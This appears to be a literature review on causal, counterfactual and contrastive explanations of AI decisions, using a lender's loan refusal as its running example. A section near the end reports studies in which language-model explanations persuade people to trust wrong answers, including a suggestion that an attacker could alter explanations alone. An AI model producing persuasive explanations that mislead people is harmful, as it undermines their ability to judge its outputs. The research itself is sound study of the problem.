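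Yet "we refused you because you missed a payment" sounds acceptable even when the lender had another sufficient reason to refuse. In experiments by Icard and colleagues, participants also rated single events as causes when either of two events was enough. But the counterfactual explanation, "if you hadn't missed a payment, we would have approved the loan", is false in the lender's case, so an applicant who hears only the causal explanation may fix her payment record and be refused again.

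Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three versions of it. In all of them, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- If the event had been different, and certain other variables had been held at certain values, the outcome would not have happened.
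- The event has no unnecessary parts. This rules out "you missed a payment and sneezed".

The versions differ in which values the other variables may take. The original version allows values they didn't actually have, as long as restoring the event also restores the outcome. We can therefore imagine that the applicant had been in her job for years. The lender would then have refused her with the missed payment and approved her without it, so the missed payment is a cause. Her short time in the job is also a cause, by the same reasoning.

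The updated version of 2005 adds a condition, prompted by an example in which A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The original version counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The updated version also requires the outcome to occur when the proposed cause is present and we make only some of those changes to the other variables. If we change only C's action, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives despite the loaded gun, so loading it is not a cause.

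Halpern's modified version of 2015 is stricter and simpler, because it lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. The applicant was new in her job, so removing the missed payment alone doesn't change the decision. The cause is now the pair of faults, and each fault is "part of a cause". Halpern thinks that what people call causes in everyday speech are often such parts. Unlike the older versions, this one distinguishes a lender who refuses people for either fault from one who refuses them only for both.

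| Event | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, when either fault is enough | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Putting an antidote in unpoisoned coffee | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

In the last row, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the man survives. Halpern expects most people to deny that the antidote saved him. But the equations have the same form as the lender's rule. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the lender refuses if there is a missed payment or a short time in the job. Since people accept the missed payment as a cause and reject the antidote, no definition that uses only the equations can match both judgments. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*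 that an account of causality also needs a theory of what is normal.

A later version by Halpern and Hitchcock considers only imagined situations that are at least as normal as the real one. The antidote matters only if the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing, which is less normal than what happened. The missed payment matters if the applicant has a clean record and a steady job, which is quite normal. The restriction therefore gives the intuitive answer in both cases, and it agrees with the experiments that found that norms affect causal judgments. However, Halpern tests his definitions on stories, not on participants, and says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

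Which causes the definitions identify also depends on how much of the mechanism the equations describe. Suppose the lender's program checks payments first and stops as soon as it finds a fault. It never checked how long the applicant had been in her job, so the missed payment alone caused the refusal. All three versions give this result once the model has a variable for each check. In the modified version, for example, we hold the job check at its actual state, in which it found no fault, and remove the missed payment, and the refusal disappears. A program that always ran both checks would refuse exactly the same people, so we would have to examine the program's internal steps to tell which kind the lender had.

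### What the listener already knows

A cause doesn't always explain anything to the person who asks. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to the set of situations the listener considers possible. In each of them, the outcome has happened. A fact explains the outcome to her if it meets these conditions:

- It would be enough to cause the outcome in every one of those situations in which it is true.
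- It contains nothing unnecessary.
- It is true in some of the situations and false in others, so she doesn't already know whether it is true.

Suppose the applicant knows the lender's rule but hasn't seen her file, which may record a missed payment, a short time in her job, or both. Either "your file shows a missed payment" or "your file shows that you started your job three months ago" would then explain the refusal. If she already knows when she started her job, only the missed payment can explain the refusal to her, although both faults are still causes under the original definition that Halpern and Pearl use. They note that another definition of cause could replace it. Under the modified definition, the missed payment would no longer be a full explanation for someone who hasn't seen her file, because she may have both faults, and the missed payment would then be only part of a cause.

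If the lender refused people for these faults only when they had both, and could also refuse them on other grounds, one fault would not be enough to explain a refusal. In Halpern and Pearl's version, it takes two arsonists' matches to burn down a forest, and naming one arsonist leads people to ask who the other was.

By this definition, "because you owe 10,000" is an odd thing to tell an applicant, since she already knows what she owes but doesn't know the lender's formula. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. They borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. A listener who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, while one who already knows that needs to hear about his job. Most loan applicants are in the first listener's position and need an explanation such as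 "we subtract four points for every thousand you owe".

Some explanations fall slightly short of the definition. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" explains her tan only if it was sunny there. If the listener thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it was, the statement is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. A partial explanation can have high goodness but little explanatory power. To someone who isn't quite certain that there was oxygen in a forest, its presence could be a nearly perfect partial explanation of a fire, but it has little explanatory power because it would hardly have led anyone to expect the fire.

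Halpern and Pearl point out that people can create an explanation by naming an unknown cause. If a television has no picture and nobody understands why, the model may contain no explanation, but adding a variable for "the unknown fault" provides one. They compare this to naming a cluster of symptoms in medicine.

### Rather than what?

These definitions explain an outcome without a contrast case. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* extends them to include one and distinguishes two kinds of question. "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" compares the real decision with an imagined one. "Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?" compares two real decisions, and Miller calls such questions bi-factual. The refused applicant's comparisons with her neighbour, her cousin and her own application last year were all bi-factual.

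For both kinds, Miller builds on Lipton's difference condition. Comparing with a real case is often easier, because the explainer can look up what happened instead of working out how an imagined approval would have come about. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that dealt with bi-factual questions, although people do ask them. In a study of an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care, some clinicians wanted to see earlier patients with similar symptoms, even if their diagnoses differed.

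A contrast case can't always narrow the explanation to one cause. Everyone the two-fault lender approves has neither fault, so the applicant differs from each of them in both. If the lender's letter mentions only one fault, the lender must have chosen it for some other reason, such as that it is the less normal of the two or the one she doesn't know about.

Researchers also use the terms "counterfactual" and "contrastive" differently. Miller objects that most methods for answering "why not" questions are counterfactual but not contrastive, because they don't state the difference between the real outcome and the alternative. Karimi and colleagues prefer to call methods like Wachter and colleagues' contrastive rather than counterfactual, because those methods ignore what the changes they describe would cause in the world.

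An explainer can know which outcomes a listener is comparing without knowing what she already believes. Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations and argue that a definition must also account for the listener's prior belief in each fact the explainer could offer. They use this definition to discuss why the outputs of large language models are hard to explain well. Like Halpern and Pearl, they make the quality of an explanation depend on who receives it. A lender that sends every applicant the same letter can't meet that standard, because one applicant may have forgotten her missed payment while another remembers it and wants to know why it counted.

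## Do people learn more from counterfactual explanations than from causal ones?

According to Byrne, counterfactuals bring an extra possibility to mind. If thinking about that possibility helps people understand a system, people who see counterfactuals should predict its decisions better than people who see causal explanations. Two papers test this directly, in a total of five experiments. Participants usually rated the counterfactuals higher, but the evidence that they learned more from counterfactuals is weak.

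### A drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to test SafeLimit, an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full or empty. In the first phase, participants guessed the app's decision for each of 40 people and then saw the right answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group saw only "John is over the limit". In the second phase, everyone judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, then filled in questionnaires about satisfaction and trust.

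| Group | Correct answers, both phases | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. Given the spread of the scores, the true difference between counterfactual and causal explanations could be from about 1.5 points in favour of causal ones to 6 points in favour of counterfactuals. Byrne, who co-wrote both papers, says in her 2026 review that causal explanations improve accuracy just as much as counterfactuals. That is possible, but the causal explanations in this study may not have improved accuracy at all.

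The counterfactual group's lead over the control group did not grow between the phases, though it probably would have if people had been building up knowledge of the app from the explanations.

The groups differed much more in their ratings. The counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group by 0.76 standard deviations and more trusting by 0.88. But the control group's ratings fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so the gap may be partly due to people disliking the causal explanations. For example, "Because he drank 4 units" only repeats a number participants could already see on the screen.

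A counterfactual explanation gives a value at which the decision changes, so a careful reader could have learned a good deal about SafeLimit's formula from 40 of them. The counterfactual group still got more than a third of the cases wrong.

Accuracy also depended on the feature. In the second phase, participants had to consider one named feature in each case. Their accuracy improved from the first phase for gender and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, but not for units, weight or duration. The improvement did not depend on the type of explanation, so it probably came from practice. Warren and colleagues suspect that features with fewer possible values are easier to understand. They recommend that automated explanations use a categorical feature, one that sorts people into groups, when a continuous one would explain the decision equally well. For example, a lender might cite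 a missed payment instead of the size of a debt.

The categorical features also help test whether the extra value in the counterfactuals mattered. For these features, the counterfactual adds no information, since people already know that the alternative to a full stomach is an empty one. If the extra value explained the counterfactual group's lead, the lead should have been larger for units, weight and duration. There was no sign of such a difference, although the study may have been too small to detect one.

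Warren and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, several types of explanation helped people predict and diagnose a system's behaviour, but "what if" explanations did not help much more than the others. In another, people used an app that recommended insulin doses. Explanations that contrasted the app's rule with an alternative made them feel they understood it better, but did not improve their predictions.

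### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne had people rate each explanation as they read it, which also made them pay attention to it. In their first experiment, 177 people saw 16 cases, each with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful the explanation was. They then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases.

About half of the participants used SafeLimit, and the others used ChemSafe, a fictional app that decides whether chemicals are safe to handle. Celar and Byrne created ChemSafe by relabelling SafeLimit's cases, for example changing units of alcohol to pH, but kept the numbers and logic the same. Any difference in results between the apps should therefore come from what people already believed about alcohol and chemicals.

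The table shows this experiment and the three that followed. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains, after excluding the variation that other factors explain.

| Experiment | People | Task | More helpful | Agreement with SafeLimit | Agreement with ChemSafe | Higher agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Predict the app | Counterfactual (ηp² = .11) | 66% | 56% | No significant difference |
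| 2 | 173 | Decide for oneself | No significant difference (ηp² = .02) | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual (ηp² = .03) |
| 3a, inverted app | 184 | Predict the app | No significant difference | 42% | 52% | No significant difference |
| 3b, inverted app | 186 | Decide for oneself | No significant difference | 43% | 53% | No significant difference |

In Experiment 1, people found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but they predicted the app's decisions equally well, and with equal confidence, after either type. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either type improved predictions. People who used ChemSafe predicted its decisions correctly only 56% of the time, and guessing would have produced 50%. The test was hard because Celar and Byrne had chosen cases close to the legal limit. If people learned little from any of the explanations,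 there was little room for a difference between the two types.

In Experiment 2, participants imagined that the details in each new case were their own, and chose whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Celar and Byrne excluded 49 people with strong views, such as that nobody should drive after even one drink. They counted a decision as accurate if it matched the app's. People made more accurate decisions after counterfactuals. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals help more with personal decisions because people use them to plan what to do next.

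The evidence for this is weak. The effect was small and varied between cases. People did better after counterfactuals in eight of the 16 cases and better after causal explanations in six. The effect was significant only in Experiment 2, but showing that the task made the difference would require comparing the two experiments directly.

The advantage also reversed when the outcome was bad. When the app's answer was "under the limit" or "safe", the counterfactual group matched it about 15 percentage points more often than the causal group. When it was "over the limit" or "not safe", the causal group matched it about 8 points more often. Celar and Byrne think explanations are more powerful when they mention the bad outcome. Counterfactual explanations do this when the real outcome was good ("he would have been over the limit if…"), and causal explanations do it when the real outcome was bad.

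But everyone had seen explanations for both outcomes in the first part, and the new cases came with no explanations, so the benefit would have to carry over from explained cases to new cases with the same outcome. A simpler possibility is that counterfactuals made people more willing to take the risk. To match "safe", a participant had to choose to drive or to handle the chemical, and the same choice failed to match "not safe". The counterfactual group therefore took the risk more often in both kinds of case, by about 15 points in safe cases and 8 in unsafe ones. Greater willingness to take the risk would by itself improve agreement in safe cases and reduce it in unsafe ones. Over all 16 cases, the net gain in agreement was only about 3.5 points. For a drink-driving app, a type of explanation that makes people more willing to drive could do harm even if it slightly improves their decisions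 on average.

### An app that is always wrong

In Experiments 3a and 3b, Celar and Byrne reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations. For example, SafeLimit might report that Elliot was under the limit "because he drank on an empty stomach". The researchers chose this unrealistic design to give people the best chance of noticing the errors.

People did seem to notice the reversal, since they found SafeLimit's explanations much less helpful than ChemSafe's (ηp² = .34 and .40), whereas in the first two experiments they had found SafeLimit's more helpful. They predicted only 42% of SafeLimit's reversed decisions, and for the other 58% they gave the answer the correct formula would have given, even though they had just seen 16 examples of the app doing the opposite. Celar and Byrne conclude that people relied on their own knowledge of alcohol, which probably also accounts for some of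 the 66% agreement in Experiment 1.

People no longer preferred counterfactuals when the app was reversed. This makes sense for SafeLimit, because an explanation of an obvious mistake is unhelpful however it is worded. It is harder to explain for ChemSafe because, as Celar and Byrne point out, that app is fictional, so its decisions can't really be right or wrong. If people prefer counterfactuals because they picture two possibilities, they should have preferred them for the reversed ChemSafe too. But in Experiment 3a, people rated counterfactual and causal explanations similarly, regardless of which app they used.

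### "More units" and "many units"

Celar and Byrne matched their counterfactual and causal explanations by content, but the wording differed in more than "if" and "because". In one counterfactual, Zoe would have been over the limit "if she had drunk more units of alcohol", while in the matching causal explanation she was under it "because she drank few units of alcohol". Twelve of the 16 explanations differed this way, with "more" or "fewer" in the counterfactual version and "many" or "few" in the causal one.

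In the same style, the loan applicant would hear either "if you had owed less" or "because you owe a lot". She might well disagree that 10,000 is a lot, but it is hard to dispute that owing less would have helped. Near the legal limit, causal explanations could describe the same number of drinks as "many" for a light person and "few" for a heavy one. People may have found causal explanations less helpful because the adjectives were vague or seemed wrong.

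Celar and Byrne defend the difference between the two kinds of explanation by arguing that only a counterfactual compares the facts with an alternative. That may be how people normally talk, but the difference makes it harder to tell why the ratings differed. Warren and colleagues used exact numbers instead of vague adjectives, but their counterfactuals included a number that the causal explanations lacked.

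Stomach fullness is a fairer comparison in both studies, since "full" and "empty" are equally precise in either type of explanation. Researchers could also add the missing boundary to the causal explanation. "We refused the loan because you owe more than 8,750" is causal but tells the applicant the same boundary as the counterfactual. If people rated it as highly as the counterfactual, the information would explain their preference better than the number of possibilities they picture.

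### What people prefer in other settings

People's preferences also depend on what they want to do. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, studied rooms in which rules control the lights, blinds and speakers. They recruited 17 people through personal contacts and showed them six scenes in which a device did something confusing. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual one and no explanation.

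Participants did not prefer either type overall. They ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactual ones, but also ranked them last more often. On five-point scales, they rated the language of the causal explanations much higher (4.24 for causal, 2.94 for counterfactual), but rated the content of the two types about equally (3.53 for causal, 3.65 for counterfactual). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing and the explanation suggested how.

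These findings are only suggestive, because there were few participants and no significance tests. The scenes in which people most favoured causal explanations came first, so participants may have needed time to get used to counterfactuals. The two kinds of explanation also often had different content. In one scene, the causal explanation for dim lighting was that only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual was that the lights would be at full brightness if a device were connected to the projector. In another, the causal explanation for a silent speaker was that "no rule was executed". Participants who preferred the counterfactual there may have done so because it was more informative.

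Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, found that counterfactuals did worse than other explanations of driving. In the first part of the study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above and wrote explanations of what a blue car did. The researchers asked for counterfactual explanations and two other types:

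- Purpose-based explanations say what the car was trying to achieve, for example that it stopped to keep pedestrians safe.
- Mechanistic explanations say what influenced it, such as pedestrians at the crossing. This is the everyday sense of a causal explanation and doesn't involve the car's software.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. Those written as mechanistic or purpose-based explanations scored slightly higher than the counterfactual ones, with coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09. The difference in trust was even smaller. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, whichever type the writer was asked for. Whether the writers thought a person or a computer was driving made no detectable difference.

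The instructions put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. For the other two types, the researchers asked people to explain why the car acted as it did or how it was influenced. For counterfactuals, they asked people to "describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions". One person answered that the car could have kept going and maybe hit the people walking. That describes another event without explaining the real one, so its low rating as an explanation is unsurprising.

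The writers also knew the car's destination and the raters did not, so raters could learn something new from a purpose-based explanation. An explanation can also be both purpose-based and counterfactual. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" is a counterfactual that reveals the car's purpose. It changes the action instead of the cause.

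The study did not test prediction, so it cannot show which type of explanation would help people anticipate what a car will do. Celar and Byrne found no difference in prediction between counterfactual and causal explanations, although Gyevnar and colleagues cite them as evidence that counterfactuals help more. People may also prefer explanations that give a purpose only when a system seems to act, as a car does when it drives to a destination. The lender's formula only adds up numbers, and any purpose belongs to the lender.

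### Large gains with X-rays

Counterfactuals had a much larger advantage in an experiment with medical images. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) explained the decisions of a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look cloudy, so the counterfactual is a version of the same X-ray with clearer lungs if the network's decision is "pneumonia", or cloudier lungs if it is "healthy".

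Mertes and colleagues produced these images by training two generators, one that turns healthy lungs into diseased ones and one that does the reverse. The training favours realistic images that the other generator can turn back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. They also added a penalty for images that failed to change the network's decision. With the penalty, 95% of the images changed the decision, compared with 38% without it.

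They then tested the explanations on 118 people, most of whom had no experience in healthcare. One group saw the counterfactual images. The other two saw feature attributions, which were maps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the network. One group's maps came from LIME, and the other's came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the network's output back through its layers to the pixels. For each of 12 X-rays, participants could move a slider from the original image to the explanation. They gave their own diagnosis, predicted the network's, and then saw the network's actual diagnosis. The network misdiagnosed half of these X-rays, so even a participant who diagnosed every X-ray correctly would have matched it only half the time.

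The people with counterfactuals predicted the network's behavior far better than the people with maps. The effect size d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) was 1.47 against LRP and 1.55 against LIME. With a d of 1.5 and normally distributed scores, the average person with counterfactuals would do better than about 93% of the people with maps. Satisfaction was also higher, by 0.70 against LRP and 0.64 against LIME.

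This may be partly because the competing explanations were weak. A map shows where in the image the network's evidence is, but not what that evidence is. Clear lungs and cloudy lungs are in the same place, so the map can look much the same for both decisions. A causal explanation such as "pneumonia, because the left lung is cloudy" would have supplied the missing information, but the study didn't include one. Its results therefore don't show that counterfactuals are better than causal explanations. Feature attributions also don't always do so badly. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between them and counterfactuals for house prices.

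Counterfactuals may also work better as images than as sentences, because a picture can show a degree of cloudiness that is hard to put into words. Mertes and colleagues expect their method to work best when texture matters, and are less sure about cases where an object's position matters. They did not test counterfactuals in words, so the study can't show how much the pictures contributed.

The task probably matters most, because participants could see the explanation while they made their prediction. A counterfactual image always aims to show the opposite of the network's decision, so the network had probably decided "pneumonia" if the lungs became clearer as participants moved the slider, and "healthy" if they became cloudier. Participants could learn this pattern from the feedback and predict the network's decisions well without understanding how it worked. Warren and colleagues would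 have created the same problem if they had asked people to predict the app's decision about John while telling them that with 3 units he would have been under the limit.

In the drink-driving experiments, people made their final predictions without any explanations. Mertes and colleagues could have tested participants this way by adding a set of X-rays without the slider. They could also have told participants the network's decision and asked whether a particular change to the X-ray would alter it, as in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual simulation.

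Participants' written descriptions of the network depend less on this trick. After the predictions, participants described in their own words what they thought the network looked for, and annotators gave them points for mentioning cloudy or clear lungs. The annotators assumed that the network relied on cloudiness because the researchers had trained it on X-rays with that label. The counterfactual group scored higher than the LRP group (d = 0.85) and the LIME group (d = 0.66). People who had seen maps often mentioned irrelevant areas instead, such as the abdomen or the armpits. The counterfactual images seem to have taught people something about the network, although the advantage was about half as large as in the predictions.

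## Can an explanation satisfy people and still mislead them?

An explanation can make people think they understand a system when they don't, and it can persuade them to accept a wrong output. Feeling satisfied with an explanation does little to protect people from either error, because satisfaction is more closely related to how much they think they have learned than to how much they remember. People misjudge their understanding even of simple devices they have used for years.

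### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil called this misjudgement the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and they fell further when participants had to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a cylinder lock.

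People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or how to do things such as cook pasta. Any difficult task might make people more modest, but that would not explain this difference.

At the end of the study, participants read an expert's explanation and reported that they now understood the device much better. They may have been right, but they did not take another test. Someone who has just read an explanation of a model's output can likewise feel that they understand the model better without having tested that understanding.

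*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair it with a phone, not learn about radio waves. A clerk who uses the lender's software every day could make the same mistake about the model inside it. People may also feel they know whatever they could easily look up. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* speculates that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

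Chromik and colleagues found that users of a system that predicts whether borrowers will default overestimated how well they understood it. This illusion may also be harder to correct when people are judging their understanding of an AI's decisions rather than a person's. When Cadario and colleagues asked participants to explain how a doctor decides whether a mark on the skin might be cancer, participants realized they understood the process less well than they had thought. Asking for an explanation of how an AI system decides was less effective at revealing this.

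### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues showed that an explanation can become more satisfying without becoming better. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes how they gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The good ones supplied a mechanism, while the bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions of each also included neuroscience that explained nothing further. The first experiment had 81 participants, all novices.

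People found explanations more satisfying when they contained neuroscience, and any reference to the brain had this effect, even without jargon. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared a good explanation with a bad one usually chose the good one, unless only the bad one contained neuroscience. In one experiment, neuroscience increased satisfaction most for bad explanations, while experts thought it made good ones worse.

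Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, reported that most attempts to reproduce such results had failed. They suspected that people's existing beliefs mattered more, and had participants read a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Participants thought the study was sound when its result agreed with their beliefs, and criticised it when the result didn't.

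Liquin and Lombrozo later found that irrelevant details slightly raised people's satisfaction with explanations, so the effect is probably real but small. A lender might make an explanation slightly more satisfying by writing "our neural network identified your debt of 10,000" instead of "you owe 10,000", although these experiments did not test references to AI.

### Arguments for wrong answers

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how such arguments affect people's judgment on questions that need no expertise. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The accepted answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms.

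The researchers took 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote one argument for and one against each answer. After reading one or both arguments, people rated how likely the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how much the average ratings differed from ratings given without any argument.

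| Argument shown | Right answers, social | Right answers, general | Wrong answers, social | Wrong answers, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by almost half a point. People still rated these answers about one point below the right ones, so the arguments made the wrong answers seem more likely to be correct without making most people prefer them.

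Surprisingly, right answers got lower ratings when raters saw arguments for them than when they saw no arguments. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others not to argue for the obvious, so arguing that a bedroom is a reasonable place to listen to the radio makes it seem less certain. Another possible reason is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so the two groups of raters may have differed. That difference would not explain why ratings of wrong answers rose with arguments for them and fell with arguments against them.

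In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used harder questions, on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation of it. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and reported what they based the rating on.

In about 65% of cases they had gone by the explanation, and then they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones:

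| Basis for the rating | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People's own knowledge seems to have helped mainly by making them more confident in right answers. They trusted wrong answers about as much when they relied on their knowledge as when they relied on the explanation. Trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones. The explanations that best preserved trust resembled expert writing, while flattery and emotional appeals mostly did worse.

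Fan and colleagues conclude that persuasive explanations are a security risk, because an attacker could change only the explanation and keep people's trust in a wrong answer. But every answer in the study came with an explanation, so the results can't show that explanations increased trust. People who did not know the answer to a hard question might have trusted right and wrong answers equally without any explanation. The study does show that the explanations did not help these people tell right answers from wrong ones.

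*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared how several kinds of explanation affected people who had to judge whether a language model's answer was correct without being able to check it. Some saw the model's written reasoning, some a summary of that reasoning, and others an explanation written after the answer. All three could make wrong answers harder to detect and lead to false trust.

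### Persuasion by counterfactuals

In the experiments that Byrne describes, the form of an explanation affected whether people changed their minds. Participants chose how to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A, but they usually prefer B when the same options are described as 400 certain deaths, or a one-in-three chance of no deaths and a two-in-three chance of 600.

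After participants had made the typical choice (A), an AI system recommended the opposite (B). About a fifth to a quarter of them switched, compared with about half when a human expert recommended it. When the AI added a counterfactual explanation, for instance that A would have led to worse outcomes in earlier cases, between a third and nearly half switched. A causal explanation, that the earlier outcomes were good because of B, did not seem to increase switching.

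Byrne thinks the counterfactual helps people consider possibilities they had neglected. Someone who chooses A because it saves 200 people may not have thought about the 400 who will die.

But the counterfactual also gives people stronger evidence for B. Even if B led to good outcomes in earlier cases, A might have done just as well, so learning that A would have led to worse outcomes gives people a reason to prefer B. Researchers could test whether the form of the explanation matters by giving a causal explanation with the same comparison: "The outcomes were better than A's would have been because of B." If that persuaded as many people as the counterfactual did, the evidence would explain the switching.

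Both programs save 200 people on average, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. But people can't check what would have happened in the earlier cases, so a false claim from the system could persuade them just as easily to take a worse option. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Byrne reports only approximate proportions from experiments by Dai and colleagues that were unpublished when she wrote.

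### Reading reasons into a model

People can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation, because they add to it. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, trace this to the concepts that people use to explain one another's behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car that enters a 20 km/h zone with debris on its camera. The software misreads the speed sign as 50, and the car drives at that speed, hits a bump nobody could see, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. People are likely to sort the causes as follows:

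- An internal representation is how the car "sees" the world. Here it takes the speed limit to be 50.
- Representation causes are the facts that produced this mistake, such as the sign and the debris.
- External causes affected the outcome without affecting what the car represented. The bump is one.

People understand a cause by comparing what happened with a contrast case. For a self-driving car with a dirty camera, the contrast case could be the same drive with a clean camera. If an explanation leaves out the cause or the contrast case, people may guess the missing part, often by imagining what they would have thought in the car's place.

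When a feature attribution method highlights words in a text, readers may look for a purpose behind the highlighting. A person may highlight a sentence because they think it is important, easy to forget, unclear or wrong. Highlighting by an attribution method only means that the words affected the output. Even students of AI attribute human-like thinking to these systems, and people do so more when the explanation is in ordinary language.

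Suppose the loan applicant reads the true explanation "because you owe 10,000" and wrongly infers that the lender's model doubts she can repay. She writes back that her parents have promised to pay off the debt next month. This might reassure a loan officer, but the formula only subtracts 40 points for her debt and has no input for promises.

Designers could discourage such guesses by explaining a model the way people explain how planes fly, without mentioning what it thinks or wants. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest letting people explore contrast cases for themselves. In their view, an explanation succeeds if it gives someone a picture of the system that further observations don't contradict. Faithfulness helps but is not strictly necessary.

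This standard depends heavily on how hard people look for contradictions. An applicant who wrongly believes that the lender's model rewards long service might discover her mistake only by testing the model on someone with long service and a large debt.

### Predicting the system or weighing the evidence

Prediction tests measure understanding better than ratings do. They can also show users the gaps in their knowledge, especially if users learn the right answers afterwards.

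Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, want users to be able to run such tests while they work. They imagine a clinic that uses a simple score to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The score adds 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised level of the protein troponin, and 0.5 for an age over 65, and it subtracts 1 for a clear cause unrelated to the heart. A patient needs 2 points to be seen that day. A nurse who changes the troponin entry can see how the score changes. The clinic later adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin changed, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. This answer sounds reasonable, but the doctor can't use it to predict anything.

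The scenario is invented, and a real chatbot might give a more definite answer. Even then, the doctor would have to change the entry and check whether the recommendation changed as the chatbot predicted.

People can predict a model's output without knowing when it is wrong. A loan officer who could predict every refusal might still not know which refused applicants would have repaid. This matters because people often use AI to improve their own decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates as new studies appear, found that people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

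A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, even when the AI is good. Suppose a loan officer judges 70% of applicants correctly and the model 80%. If she can't tell who is right when they disagree, and chooses at random, she will be right 75% of the time. She would do better to follow the model every time, and better still if she could recognise its mistakes. The meta-analytic average covers work with AI in general, so it doesn't show whether explanations make this problem better or worse.

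In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed an alternative he calls evaluative AI. The system provides evidence for and against the options a person is considering, instead of recommending a decision and defending it, so the person does not have to start from the machine's answer. Many existing methods, including feature attributions and contrastive explanations, can supply the evidence.

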